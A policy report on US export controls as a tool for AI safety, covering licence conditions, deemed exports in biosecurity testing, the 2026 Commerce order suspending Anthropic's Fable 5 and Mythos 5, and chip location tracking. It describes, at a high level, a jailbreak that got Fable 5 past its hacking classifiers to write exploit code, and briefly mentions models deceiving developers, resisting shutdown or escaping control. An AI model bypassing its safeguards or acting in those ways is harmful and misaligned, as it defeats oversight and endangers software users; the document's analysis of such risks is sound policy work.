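BIS already requires some security measures. Under its January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, set out in the Federal Register, the recipient must screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places, and an independent laboratory must check the chips in each shipment before they leave the United States. The October 2024 *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* lets BIS approve trusted foreign data centres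 in advance, subject to security conditions, so that they can receive chips without a separate licence each time.

Requiring reports on how customers use the chips would be a modest extension of current controls. A cloud company that wanted 50,000 chips for a data centre in Brazil might have to tell BIS whenever a customer trained a model above a certain size. BIS could justify this as a way to detect military projects or evasion, and safety officials would also learn about the training run.

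Safety testing would be a larger step because someone would have to test the models that run on the chips, whereas the laboratory in the January 2026 policy tests the chips themselves. BIS could probably defend a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since preventing the spread of such weapons is one of ECRA's purposes. It would have more trouble defending a test of whether a model deceives its developers or resists being shut down, unless an international agreement called for one.

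BIS could also revive the control-list entry for model weights and refuse to license the export of a new model until evaluators had tested it. In 2025 officials thought American developers might need to store models overseas to give foreign customers good service, so developers would have some commercial reason to accept the condition. But they could avoid it by serving those customers from data centres in the United States. Licence conditions generally have this weakness, because they bind only companies that need a licence, and the companies training the most capable models can do so at home.

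### Reaching particular companies and people

BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a general rule. Section 4813 provides for such individual notices, and section 4817 allows them as interim controls on emerging technologies. If a confidential test showed that a model had a dangerous ability, officials could restrict its export within days without publishing details that might help someone reproduce the ability. A competitor with an equally dangerous model would be unaffected until it received its own letter. In June 2026 the government showed, in an order to the American developer Anthropic, that it was willing to use export controls on a particular AI model.

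BIS can use the Entity List to cut off a foreign laboratory from American chips and software, which could put pressure on a developer that ignored an international safety agreement. Without such an agreement, it is uncertain whether carelessness alone would justify a listing, because section 4813 ties the list to ECRA's purposes on weapons, terrorism, military programmes and attacks on infrastructure. The list cannot be used against American companies. It is also subject to changes of policy. In November 2025, BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations (Federal Register, 2025).

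ECRA also restricts how "United States persons", which include American citizens and companies, may support work on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and some related facilities, or support foreign military, security and intelligence services. These limits apply wherever the person is, and some apply even if no controlled item changes hands, so an engineer could break them by giving advice. BIS could use them to stop Americans from helping a foreign army build an AI system, or from knowingly using AI to help someone make a biological weapon. The list does not include training a powerful general model, but Congress could add it, as it added foreign security services in 2022.

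When someone releases controlled technical information to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. AI developers employ many foreign nationals, and the developers' internal models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. A foreign employee who got such a model to produce controlled information about, say, missile guidance could cause a violation.

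Just Security suggests that developers handle this with technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. A developer would log how staff use internal models, screen personnel, secure its systems and undergo regular audits. These measures could also improve safety by helping the developer notice an employee misusing a model or a model behaving strangely. But the legal reason for the plans is the nationality of the staff. A developer that employed only Americans would have much less reason to adopt them, even though its models would be no safer.

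The public versions of models may create exports too. The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, asked models from four leading developers for information about military technology. Every model produced material that probably fell under the State Department's arms export rules in at least one category, even though the testers did not try to get around its safeguards. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct. Just Security argues that the company running a closed model is the most likely "exporter" when a foreign user receives such an answer, and that it could be liable even if the user deceived the model. No agency had issued authoritative guidance on this when Just Security published its analysis. Strict enforcement would give developers a strong reason to test their models, but they cannot reliably tell who a user is or whether each answer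 contains controlled information.

### When safety tests need an export licence

The rules on deemed exports can also hinder safety work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) examines tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators ask a model to design pathogens, plan laboratory work or solve problems that would stop a novice, and record how easily they can get past its safeguards. Many of the best evaluators are foreign nationals, and both the questions and the answers may contain controlled information.

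Suppose a British expert in San Francisco reviews a model's unpublished advice on producing ricin. Showing her the results may count as an export to the United Kingdom. BIS requires no licence for certain biological technology going to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, so the developer might not need one in this case. Showing the results to an expert from a non-member country would probably require a licence, which can take a month or more, while developers usually want to finish their tests within weeks.

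The State Department's rules are stricter. They cover information about biological agents modified for military use, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not apply to it. If the ricin test moved on to weaponised anthrax, the same British expert might need approval from a second agency. Under the limits on United States persons, a tester who gets a model to describe a weapon might also worry about having assisted in its design. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest testing should not count as assistance, but they want BIS to confirm this.

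A developer can delay its release, use only American testers, or take the legal risk. It might also test less. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is good evidence that companies see a problem, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not describe any test that a company cancelled or any tester the government punished, so it is hard to tell how much safety work the rules have prevented.

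The two agencies could fix much of this without Congress. They could publish guidance, process evaluators' requests faster, and create exceptions for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for audit. They could also issue multi-year authorisations, which existing law allows. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep some liability for developers whose public models reveal controlled information, because the threat of penalties encourages testing. Joint tests with Chinese experts would be much harder to exempt, because China is outside the Australia Group and under an American arms embargo.

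### What would need a new statute?

ECRA gives BIS power over exports, transfers abroad and certain activities of Americans. Its main gap for AI safety is that it gives BIS no general power to license the training of AI models in the United States. When Biden required developers to report their largest training runs in 2023, he relied on another statute, the Defense Production Act. The table shows how ECRA's powers apply to the main proposals for using export law for safety.

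| Proposed use | Is ECRA enough? |
|---|---|
| Security standards and customer screening for exported chips | Yes, BIS already requires them in some cases |
| Reports on large training runs in foreign data centres | Probably, as a licence condition |
| Tests for weapons risks before a model's weights go abroad | Probably, if BIS restores a control on weights |
| Tests for loss of control before weights go abroad | Doubtful without an international agreement or a new statutory purpose |
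| A registry of all AI chips inside the United States | No |
| Licences or safety tests for models trained and used at home | No |
| Equal limits on American and Chinese training | Only for exports; the limits on American companies need a separate law |

Congress could fill the gap by amending ECRA, for instance by adding accidental harm to its purposes and advanced AI training to the activities it controls. BIS could then act quickly under a law it knows. But ECRA's exemptions from public comment and ordinary judicial review would also apply to the new controls unless Congress changed them. Courts have accepted these exemptions for decisions about foreign trade and national security, but companies would have a stronger case for ordinary procedures if officials were deciding which models they could train and use in their own country.

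## What happened when the US used export controls on an AI model?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had enforced export controls on the chips that run AI models, but never on access to a model. It lifted the order eighteen days later, after Anthropic had strengthened a safeguard and promised to cooperate more closely on testing.

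### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

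Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way round them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompting got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

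The licence requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. The order was meant to reduce a danger, but it also interrupted a safety test. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models.

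The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

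Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later ran the same tasks on other models, and all of them, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

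Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. Officials could still have had reason to worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. If Fable's safeguards failed completely, the public would get Mythos's hacking abilities, and a small bypass might be the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that this bypass got through only that margin. On 30 June it said that no one had yet found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

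The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said that officials never raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the controls. If the report is right, it would explain why Lutnick's letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which has little obvious connection with a flaw that Amazon found. But the report relies on a single anonymous source, who did not identify the group or explain how it gained access.

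### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name everyone who would get it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

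By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, at the price of flagging more harmless coding requests. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Anthropic also made four commitments:

- **Early access.** Government evaluators will receive models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work beside them during the tests.
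- **Information about failures.** Anthropic will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and share its threat reports before publication.
- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's AI security priorities and provide a significant amount of compute for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

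The order only partly explains these promises, which Anthropic describes as a mixture of new proposals and work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions, without elaborating, a commitment to work on "protocols and standards". Anthropic's announcement sets no deadlines or penalties. The promises focus on misuse and national security, although evaluators with early access could also test whether a model resists human control.

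### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The first was ECRA's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, in section 4817(b)(1). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using section 744.22(b) to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

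It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights would be the easiest thing to control, but they stay on the company's servers even when customers use the model. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

The possibility that some answers contain controlled information could justify restricting those answers, but it would hardly justify banning a Canadian from using Fable 5 to draft a contract. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

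The order is easier to justify legally if using the model counts as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that counting use as an export is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the source code or the design.

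The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering object code, the machine-readable version of a program. With a lot of work, a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. If the rule doesn't treat object code as a controlled release despite this risk, it is hard to see why it should treat a chatbot's answers as one.

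BIS's past advice that cloud services fall outside its rules also counts against the order. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose Canadian developers relied on Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

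### Why Anthropic?

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that is-informed letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular foreign buyers. It calls the breadth of this order unprecedented and says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. It says Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and whether other companies' models might face similar restrictions.

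Much of the speculation was about retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection with the export order. A federal judge in California later ruled that the Pentagon's label was retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, but a divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon keep excluding the company's models. Given this dispute, a secret letter from the same administration was unlikely to persuade people that safety was the only reason for the order, although the court cases don't show why Lutnick acted in June.

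Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know what standard Commerce had applied. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four of them asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same ability, who did the technical evaluation, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for an is-informed letter.

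### New dangers or any sensitive ability?

The answer to the four members' question about other models depends on a choice that Hoefer (2026) describes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. The government could control a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow, which Hoefer calls the incremental-risk approach. It could instead control any model with a sensitive ability, even if that ability is already widely available.

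Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of flaw in banking software, as can five public models. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials would not restrict the new model, because a ban would burden its American developer and barely hinder a foreign hacker. The capability-based approach would let them restrict it anyway. The argument for doing so is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late.

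Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk approach. If weaker models can write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 takes little away from an attacker. Someone who cares only about whether a model has a dangerous ability would reject this defence, but would then have to explain why the weaker models stayed on sale. Anthropic warned that applying the government's June standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt" new releases of frontier models.

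Incremental risk has a safety weakness because each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could become very dangerous without any of them being much worse than the one before. Hoefer also doubts that agencies have the expertise to track what every model in the world can do, and he expects them to drift towards the capability-based approach because it is easier to administer. CAISI already tests models before release, but the government has no published standard for which findings should lead to which restrictions.

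Anthropic is drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others can find the technique. The first criterion uses the incremental-risk approach, which suits developers. But with a shared scale, Anthropic and the government could have argued in June about specific criteria rather than whether the bypass was "serious".

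### GPT-5.6 and the months since

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the government restrained a second developer, this time without using export controls. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

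OpenAI said the limited release was voluntary but not how it preferred to launch models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official said the company had not needed approval and that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and rules out mandatory licensing.

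Kessler was more open about the pressure. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Anthropic order may well have made OpenAI more willing to agree. But by 26 June OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so its cooperation began before Lutnick sent his first letter.

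No second export order on a model appears to have become public by early December 2026. BIS sends is-informed letters privately, so a narrow order could have gone unnoticed, but not one that took a popular model offline. In November, BIS returned to controlling chips, where its legal authority is stronger, with a remote access rule that does not cover access to models.

### Could the same tool serve safety?

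Within hours of receiving the June order by letter, a company withdrew a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Officials would want a power like this if evaluators discovered that a public model was helping amateurs make a pathogen. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued for such a power, provided it relied on outside assessments and included protection against favouritism.

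The scope of the power is much less encouraging. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that could check nationality might have kept the model running for every American, including criminals. The order would have offered even less protection against an accident, because a model could escape its developer's control as easily during an American's session as during a foreigner's. Up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Some will have become citizens or permanent residents, but a ban by nationality could still stop many of the people who make a model safer from working on it.

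Some people concerned with AI safety also worried about the incentives. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, complains that the government had singled out a developer that had publicised its model's hacking abilities and accepted unusually tight limits on its use. Other developers might respond by publicising less, and outside researchers may hesitate to report a flaw if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

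Foreign customers had reason to look for other suppliers. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present both as responses to the order, but companies can't train such models that quickly, so the order probably changed the marketing more than the products. The announcements also don't show how many customers left.

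The concern has precedent, however. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, lists night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers and foreign governments to find alternatives. Losing buyers this way would matter for safety because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

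BIS could make the tool more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that it use a temporary category of the control list to publish the technical characteristics that worry it, so every developer would know in advance when a model might need a licence. That would address some of the complaints about secrecy and unequal treatment, though it still wouldn't keep a dangerous model from Americans.

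## Could chip tracking built to stop smuggling also verify a safety agreement?

After an AI chip is exported, BIS usually learns where it is only by sending an officer to look. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass as part of its annual defence bill, would require evidence that exported chips have not reached China or other embargoed countries. Inspectors checking an agreement to limit dangerous AI could use some of that evidence. But they would also need to know what the chips compute, and to count chips the Act would not cover, including those inside the United States and those Chinese companies make for themselves.

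### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that goes abroad or changes hands there. This means any reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and it need not be part of the chip. As Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee's text offers about four options, and the Commerce Department decides which to require. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a redraft from June for the defence bill, describes them as follows:

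- Someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable periodically attests that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of them, including during repair and disposal.
- A trusted server sends the chip a message and uses the reply to check its location. The chip needs only suitable software or firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware.
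- Commerce accepts another method, or a combination, that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might demand signals from chips at a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept a signed statement from Microsoft about a data centre in Ireland. Many exported chips might therefore never have to report their location.

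If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until about July 2027 to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to use, and until September to propose regulations. The requirement would be due by December 2027, a year after enactment. The original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed only 180 days and required location verification. Under the newer version, Commerce would have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could take two more years to require them. Rehman considers this far too slow, given how fast AI is advancing, but notes that these are deadlines and Commerce could move sooner.

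Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". A data centre that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice. The June redraft keeps the word. It also changes "includes" in the March text to "may include", so the final rule no longer has to contain a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

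Huizenga's text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Commerce could demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, sells or transfers the chips. Of the text's clauses, this one has the most obvious use for a safety agreement. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a treaty. The record would resemble the inventory that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but the text does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States.

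### How a reply time limits a chip's location

Phones find their position by satellite, but satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and the owner could fake them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the main alternative, which measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A "landmark" server in a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
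2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* explains that the signature shows the reply came from a genuine chip. (GeoComply sells location checks.)
3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

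No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the chip answers within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13.3 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in mainland China.

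The chip is probably much closer than 750 km, because light travels through glass fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes some time to sign. But someone with a faster radio link could fool an official who assumed the slower speed, so the cautious calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum.

A fast reply can prove that a chip is outside China, because the owner has no way to make a reply arrive sooner. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is inside, since the owner or the network could have delayed it. If the chip takes 20 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes Hainan, or it could be in Singapore on a congested network. To narrow the area, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, or check where the circles from several landmarks overlap. If the replies stay slow, officials have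 a reason to visit, as AI Frontiers points out.

The test is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a chip would have to respond to a landmark in Hanoi within 0.9 milliseconds for the test to rule out that the chip is in China.

Even a fast reply proves only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. If a smuggler could copy the key out of a chip in Shenzhen, a computer in Singapore could use it to answer by itself. Without the key, that computer would have to forward the messages to Shenzhen and back, which would take too long. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

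The reply also contains no information about the customer. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would therefore do little to enforce the remote access rule.

### Trials and Nvidia's own software

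Small trials have already tested the use of reply times to locate AI chips. In its influential 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS judged that developers could soon add such a system through software alone. IAPS estimated that setting it up and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that a start-up has since programmed an H100 to exchange messages with Google data centres around the world and located it to within 500 km. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, cites demonstrations on H100s as a reason to pass the bill. The start-up programmed the chip to cooperate, so its trial is good evidence that the measurement works but weak evidence that the system would withstand a smuggler.

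The most thorough public assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, is more cautious. It compares reply-time checks with other tracking tools and with inspections by mail, by video and in person, and concludes that the best system would combine a central set of landmark servers with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and predicts that the system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it also says that the system has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

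CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands. Without this, a server might correctly locate a chip in Thailand but have no record that its owner had promised to keep it in Malaysia.

Nvidia now has its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the software, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, it judges location partly from communication delays. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes a similar tool that Google's parent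 company, Alphabet, reportedly uses to protect its own AI chips against theft.

By comparison, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A front company that planned to send its chips there would be unlikely to install Fleet Intelligence willingly, although Nvidia could refuse to sell it more chips. Honest buyers have more reason to accept the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive with customers in Malaysia who called the new rules time-consuming but said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval.

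### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

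Foster wants the bill to pass, and he concedes that the company "never put anything in writing". But he knows the subject, having worked as a particle physicist and designed chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

The industry association and Foster could both be right, because they may have been discussing different tasks. Nvidia's engineers can probably make a chip respond to a server. It is much harder to run a compulsory system for chips that pass through several owners and countries, some of which restrict the transfer of data abroad. Nvidia's November announcement weakens the claim that basic location checks are infeasible, although the company hasn't said Fleet Intelligence would satisfy the Act. If signals proved impractical somewhere, Commerce could use audits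 or attestations instead, so the association's objection applies to only one of the bill's options.

### From where a chip is to what it does

Tracking for export control usually only needs to identify the country a chip is in. The area within 750 km of Singapore includes nearly all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, and none of it is a forbidden destination. But tracking for a safety agreement would probably have to distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one 50 km away.

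More landmarks would help only up to a point. Each millisecond of reply time adds 150 km to the possible distance, so the server could place a chip within 1 km of a landmark only if the reply arrived in less than 7 millionths of a second. Processing the message would probably take longer than that. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the site to find out which building the chips were in. If they could visit without warning, the audits in the Chip Security Act would be more useful for a safety agreement than the signals.

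After locating the chips, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a total that 32,000 H100s could reach in about 90 days. A location check could confirm that the chips were in Malaysia, but it couldn't show whether they were training a banned model.

A meter inside each chip could count its operations. If the total for the data centre were 10^25 over the 90 days, nobody could have completed a forbidden run there in that time, and inspectors wouldn't need to know anything else about the work. If the total were 10^26, inspectors couldn't tell from the meters alone whether a forbidden run had taken place, because the chips might have used that much compute to serve users.

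To help verify a safety agreement, the chips would have to record something about the model. A model's weights change throughout training and stay fixed once it is finished. A chip could occasionally compute a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short code that changes if the weights do but does not reveal them. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out a version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer keeps a record of the training run, and inspectors repeat small parts of the run to see whether they get the same fingerprints. A false record would probably fail this check.

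Training methods that rely on trial answers are harder to distinguish from serving users, because the weights stay fixed while the model generates the answers. Inspectors would need records covering a longer period, or information about where the answers went.

These measures are at very different stages of development:

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | State in late 2026 |
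|---|---|---|
| Which country is the chip in? | Reply times and site visits | Trials on H100s; Nvidia's software covers over 100,000 chips |
| Is it the same chip? | A secret key or a physical fingerprint | Keys are in use; Tee and Happel's fingerprints have passed small tests |
| How much has it computed? | A counter that the owner can't alter | Operators can monitor performance, but the other side would have to trust their figures |
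| Has it trained a forbidden model? | Protected records and repeated samples of the training | Research proposals |

The last two need firmware that the owner can't change and a safe place to store the records. Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence can already check chips' integrity cryptographically, which is one of the necessary parts, but it is designed for customers checking their own equipment. A government that broke an agreement would own the chips and could have excellent engineers work on them for years. No public test appears to have shown that a chip's records would survive such tampering.

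Congress is not asking for these features either. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to study ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use", which might allow for usage records, but it never mentions checking workloads. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical hardware changes.

Location tracking would still support a system of usage records, because inspectors can't check how a chip was used if it has disappeared. If a country declared 50,000 chips and inspectors could find only 45,000, they would know to look for a hidden site. But they would need a list of chips from every supplier, and the Chip Security Act would produce a list only of exported ones.

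### Who would trust the result?

China has already objected to the possibility of tracking. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access) in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors, kill switches or spyware.

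Beijing had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so the accusation may not have been only about security. But the security concern was not absurd. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, people familiar with the practice said US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers, usually in the packaging and in one 2024 case inside the servers. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, but a Chinese official could believe that and still wonder whether US agencies had added them during shipping.

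The Chip Security Act doesn't order a kill switch, but it contains no general ban on one. Huizenga's text says that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that seriously weakens a chip's security. It also leaves Commerce's other powers under export control law untouched. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, overstates the bill's effect by saying that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches and back doors, the features that China fears.

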